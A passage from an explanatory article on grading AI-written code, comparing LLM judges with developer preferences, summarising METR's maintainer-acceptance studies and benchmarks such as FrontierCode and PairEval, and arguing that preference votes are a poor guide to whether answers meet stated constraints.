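Five judges gave clarity significantly too little weight in code completion, and four gave too much to "functional and logical alignment". GPT-5.1 scored alignment by reading the code, so it isn't the same as functional correctness. In one example, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than on that day. The first suggestion looped over every day, while the second set the first day's result separately and looped over the rest. GPT-5.1 scored the first suggestion as better aligned and the second as clearer. Five of the eight judges that kept their choice preferred the first suggestion, but the developer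 picked the second.

In chat, four judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code, and three gave too little to details specific to the user's problem.

The results for editing are weaker. The paper suggests that judges mainly check whether an edit satisfies the constraints by making the requested change, while developers also want clearer code. But of the three judges that weighted clarity significantly differently from developers, two gave it less weight and one gave it more. No judge's weight on following instructions differed significantly from the developers', in editing or in chat. The suggestion may be right, but the regression doesn't directly show that judges give compliance more weight than developers do.

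Some of the gaps are probably due to chance. Comparing 13 judges on 30 criteria gives 390 comparisons, of which about 20 would pass a 95% test by chance alone, and 35 passed in total. Gaps that several judges share are more believable, which supports the findings on completion and chat. A criterion's weight can also reflect something missing from the list of criteria. If clear answers tend to have fewer bugs, developers who care only about bugs would appear to care about clarity.

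A judge can match people well on single constraints and still predict their overall choices poorly, because those choices also depend on how people weigh everything else. For example, in *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen judge matched 60.4% of human preferences when it gave one overall verdict. Existing methods that score each answer separately on a list of criteria and then compare the totals did worse.

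Accuracy rose to 66.3% when the judge compared the two answers directly on each criterion, ignored verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and received guidance based on its past disagreements with people. Separate rubric items are still the right way to check compliance, since whether B uses a set doesn't depend on the other answer. But adding up the item scores is a poor way to predict which answer someone will prefer.

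### Would a maintainer accept it?

Unlike voters on a website, a project's maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept. In METR's study of 95 tasks from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), maintainers refused about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. One reason was poor code quality, which included wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards.

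As models improved, maintainers' reasons for rejecting their changes shifted. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about quality, whereas the older model's changes had often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A pass rate based only on tests would miss most of the gap between GPT-5 and Anthropic's models.

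Maintainers are strict with human-written code too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

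METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in this adjustment. With 47 changes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives more detail about the faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The researchers reviewed 15 of its changes themselves and found none ready to merge. Only four of these had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or faulty documentation, and three had problems with formatting or types. The researchers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. Four changes are too few for reliable percentages, but a written rubric could have covered most of the faults.

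A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, turns maintainers' preferences into grading criteria before anyone sees an answer, so the same standard applies to every model. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each and defined what counts as mergeable in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by the maintainers that includes the project's conventions.

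### Code that people can use and review

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), 49 experienced programmers nearly always valued code that passed its tests. They often valued code that failed too, because they cared how much effort an answer would take to adapt. A score that combined test results with similarity to a reference solution matched their judgments better than either did alone.

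*Beyond Pass@k* introduces PairEval, which evaluates code from the reviewer's perspective. It contains 1,800 coding tasks with profiles of developers' preferred styles and review notes, based on 120 developers. Each answer's score combines readability, adherence to the developer's style and ease of review.

Across six models, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. The paper concludes that the two are related but distinct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the base models but not the best pass rate. With only six models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect.

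The study's results on reviewing are more useful for grading. When the researchers optimized code for their score, mean review time fell by 28% and the share of defects that reviewers found rose by 15 percentage points. If readable code helps reviewers find bugs, a team has a practical reason to enforce its style rules. Training a model on pairs of better and worse answers raised its score by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by only one percentage point. The combined score doesn't show which of its three parts helped, so graders can't use it to decide how many points to deduct for a missing comment.

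### Should preference settle the grade?

The best argument for using preference is that whoever sets a constraint can also waive it. On LMArena, the voter wrote the prompt. If they asked for code without sets, noticed the set in B and chose B anyway, it seems pointless for a benchmark to score A as the better answer for them.

But a vote doesn't show whether the voter noticed the breach. A and B give the same outputs, and B is shorter, so a voter who runs both and glances at the code could easily choose B without remembering the ban. Breaches are harder to spot in longer answers. In the chat examples that Mittal and colleagues used, the code in the two answers typically differed by 123 lines, compared with five in code completion. Running the code may not reveal a breach of a time limit, because C is fast enough on any list a voter is likely to type in.

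The voter may also not be the person who needs the constraint. The ban on sets may serve a teacher or users whose devices have no sets, and security rules often protect people who never see the code. In these cases, the people harmed by breaking the constraint don't vote, so a majority for B is weak evidence of what grade it should get.

Preferences are also relative. If B beats D in every vote, people prefer B to D, but B still uses a set. A vote produces a winner even when both answers break the ban.

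Suppose developers overlook the ban and prefer B, which breaks it, to A 70% of the time. A model judge that always enforces the ban would match only 30% of their choices and score worse than a coin toss. Training it to predict the votes better would teach it to overlook the ban too. A judge of compliance therefore needs to be tested against careful verdicts on each constraint, not on how well it predicts votes.

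Preferences are a better guide to matters the task leaves open, such as names, layout or how much to explain. They can also help a course or team decide how serious a breach is, provided the people asked know about the breach and would have to deal with its consequences. A team could show its maintainers A and B with the ban stated and the set highlighted, and ask whether they would accept each one and how many points B should lose. Their answers would be much more useful for grading B than 800,000 votes on other prompts.
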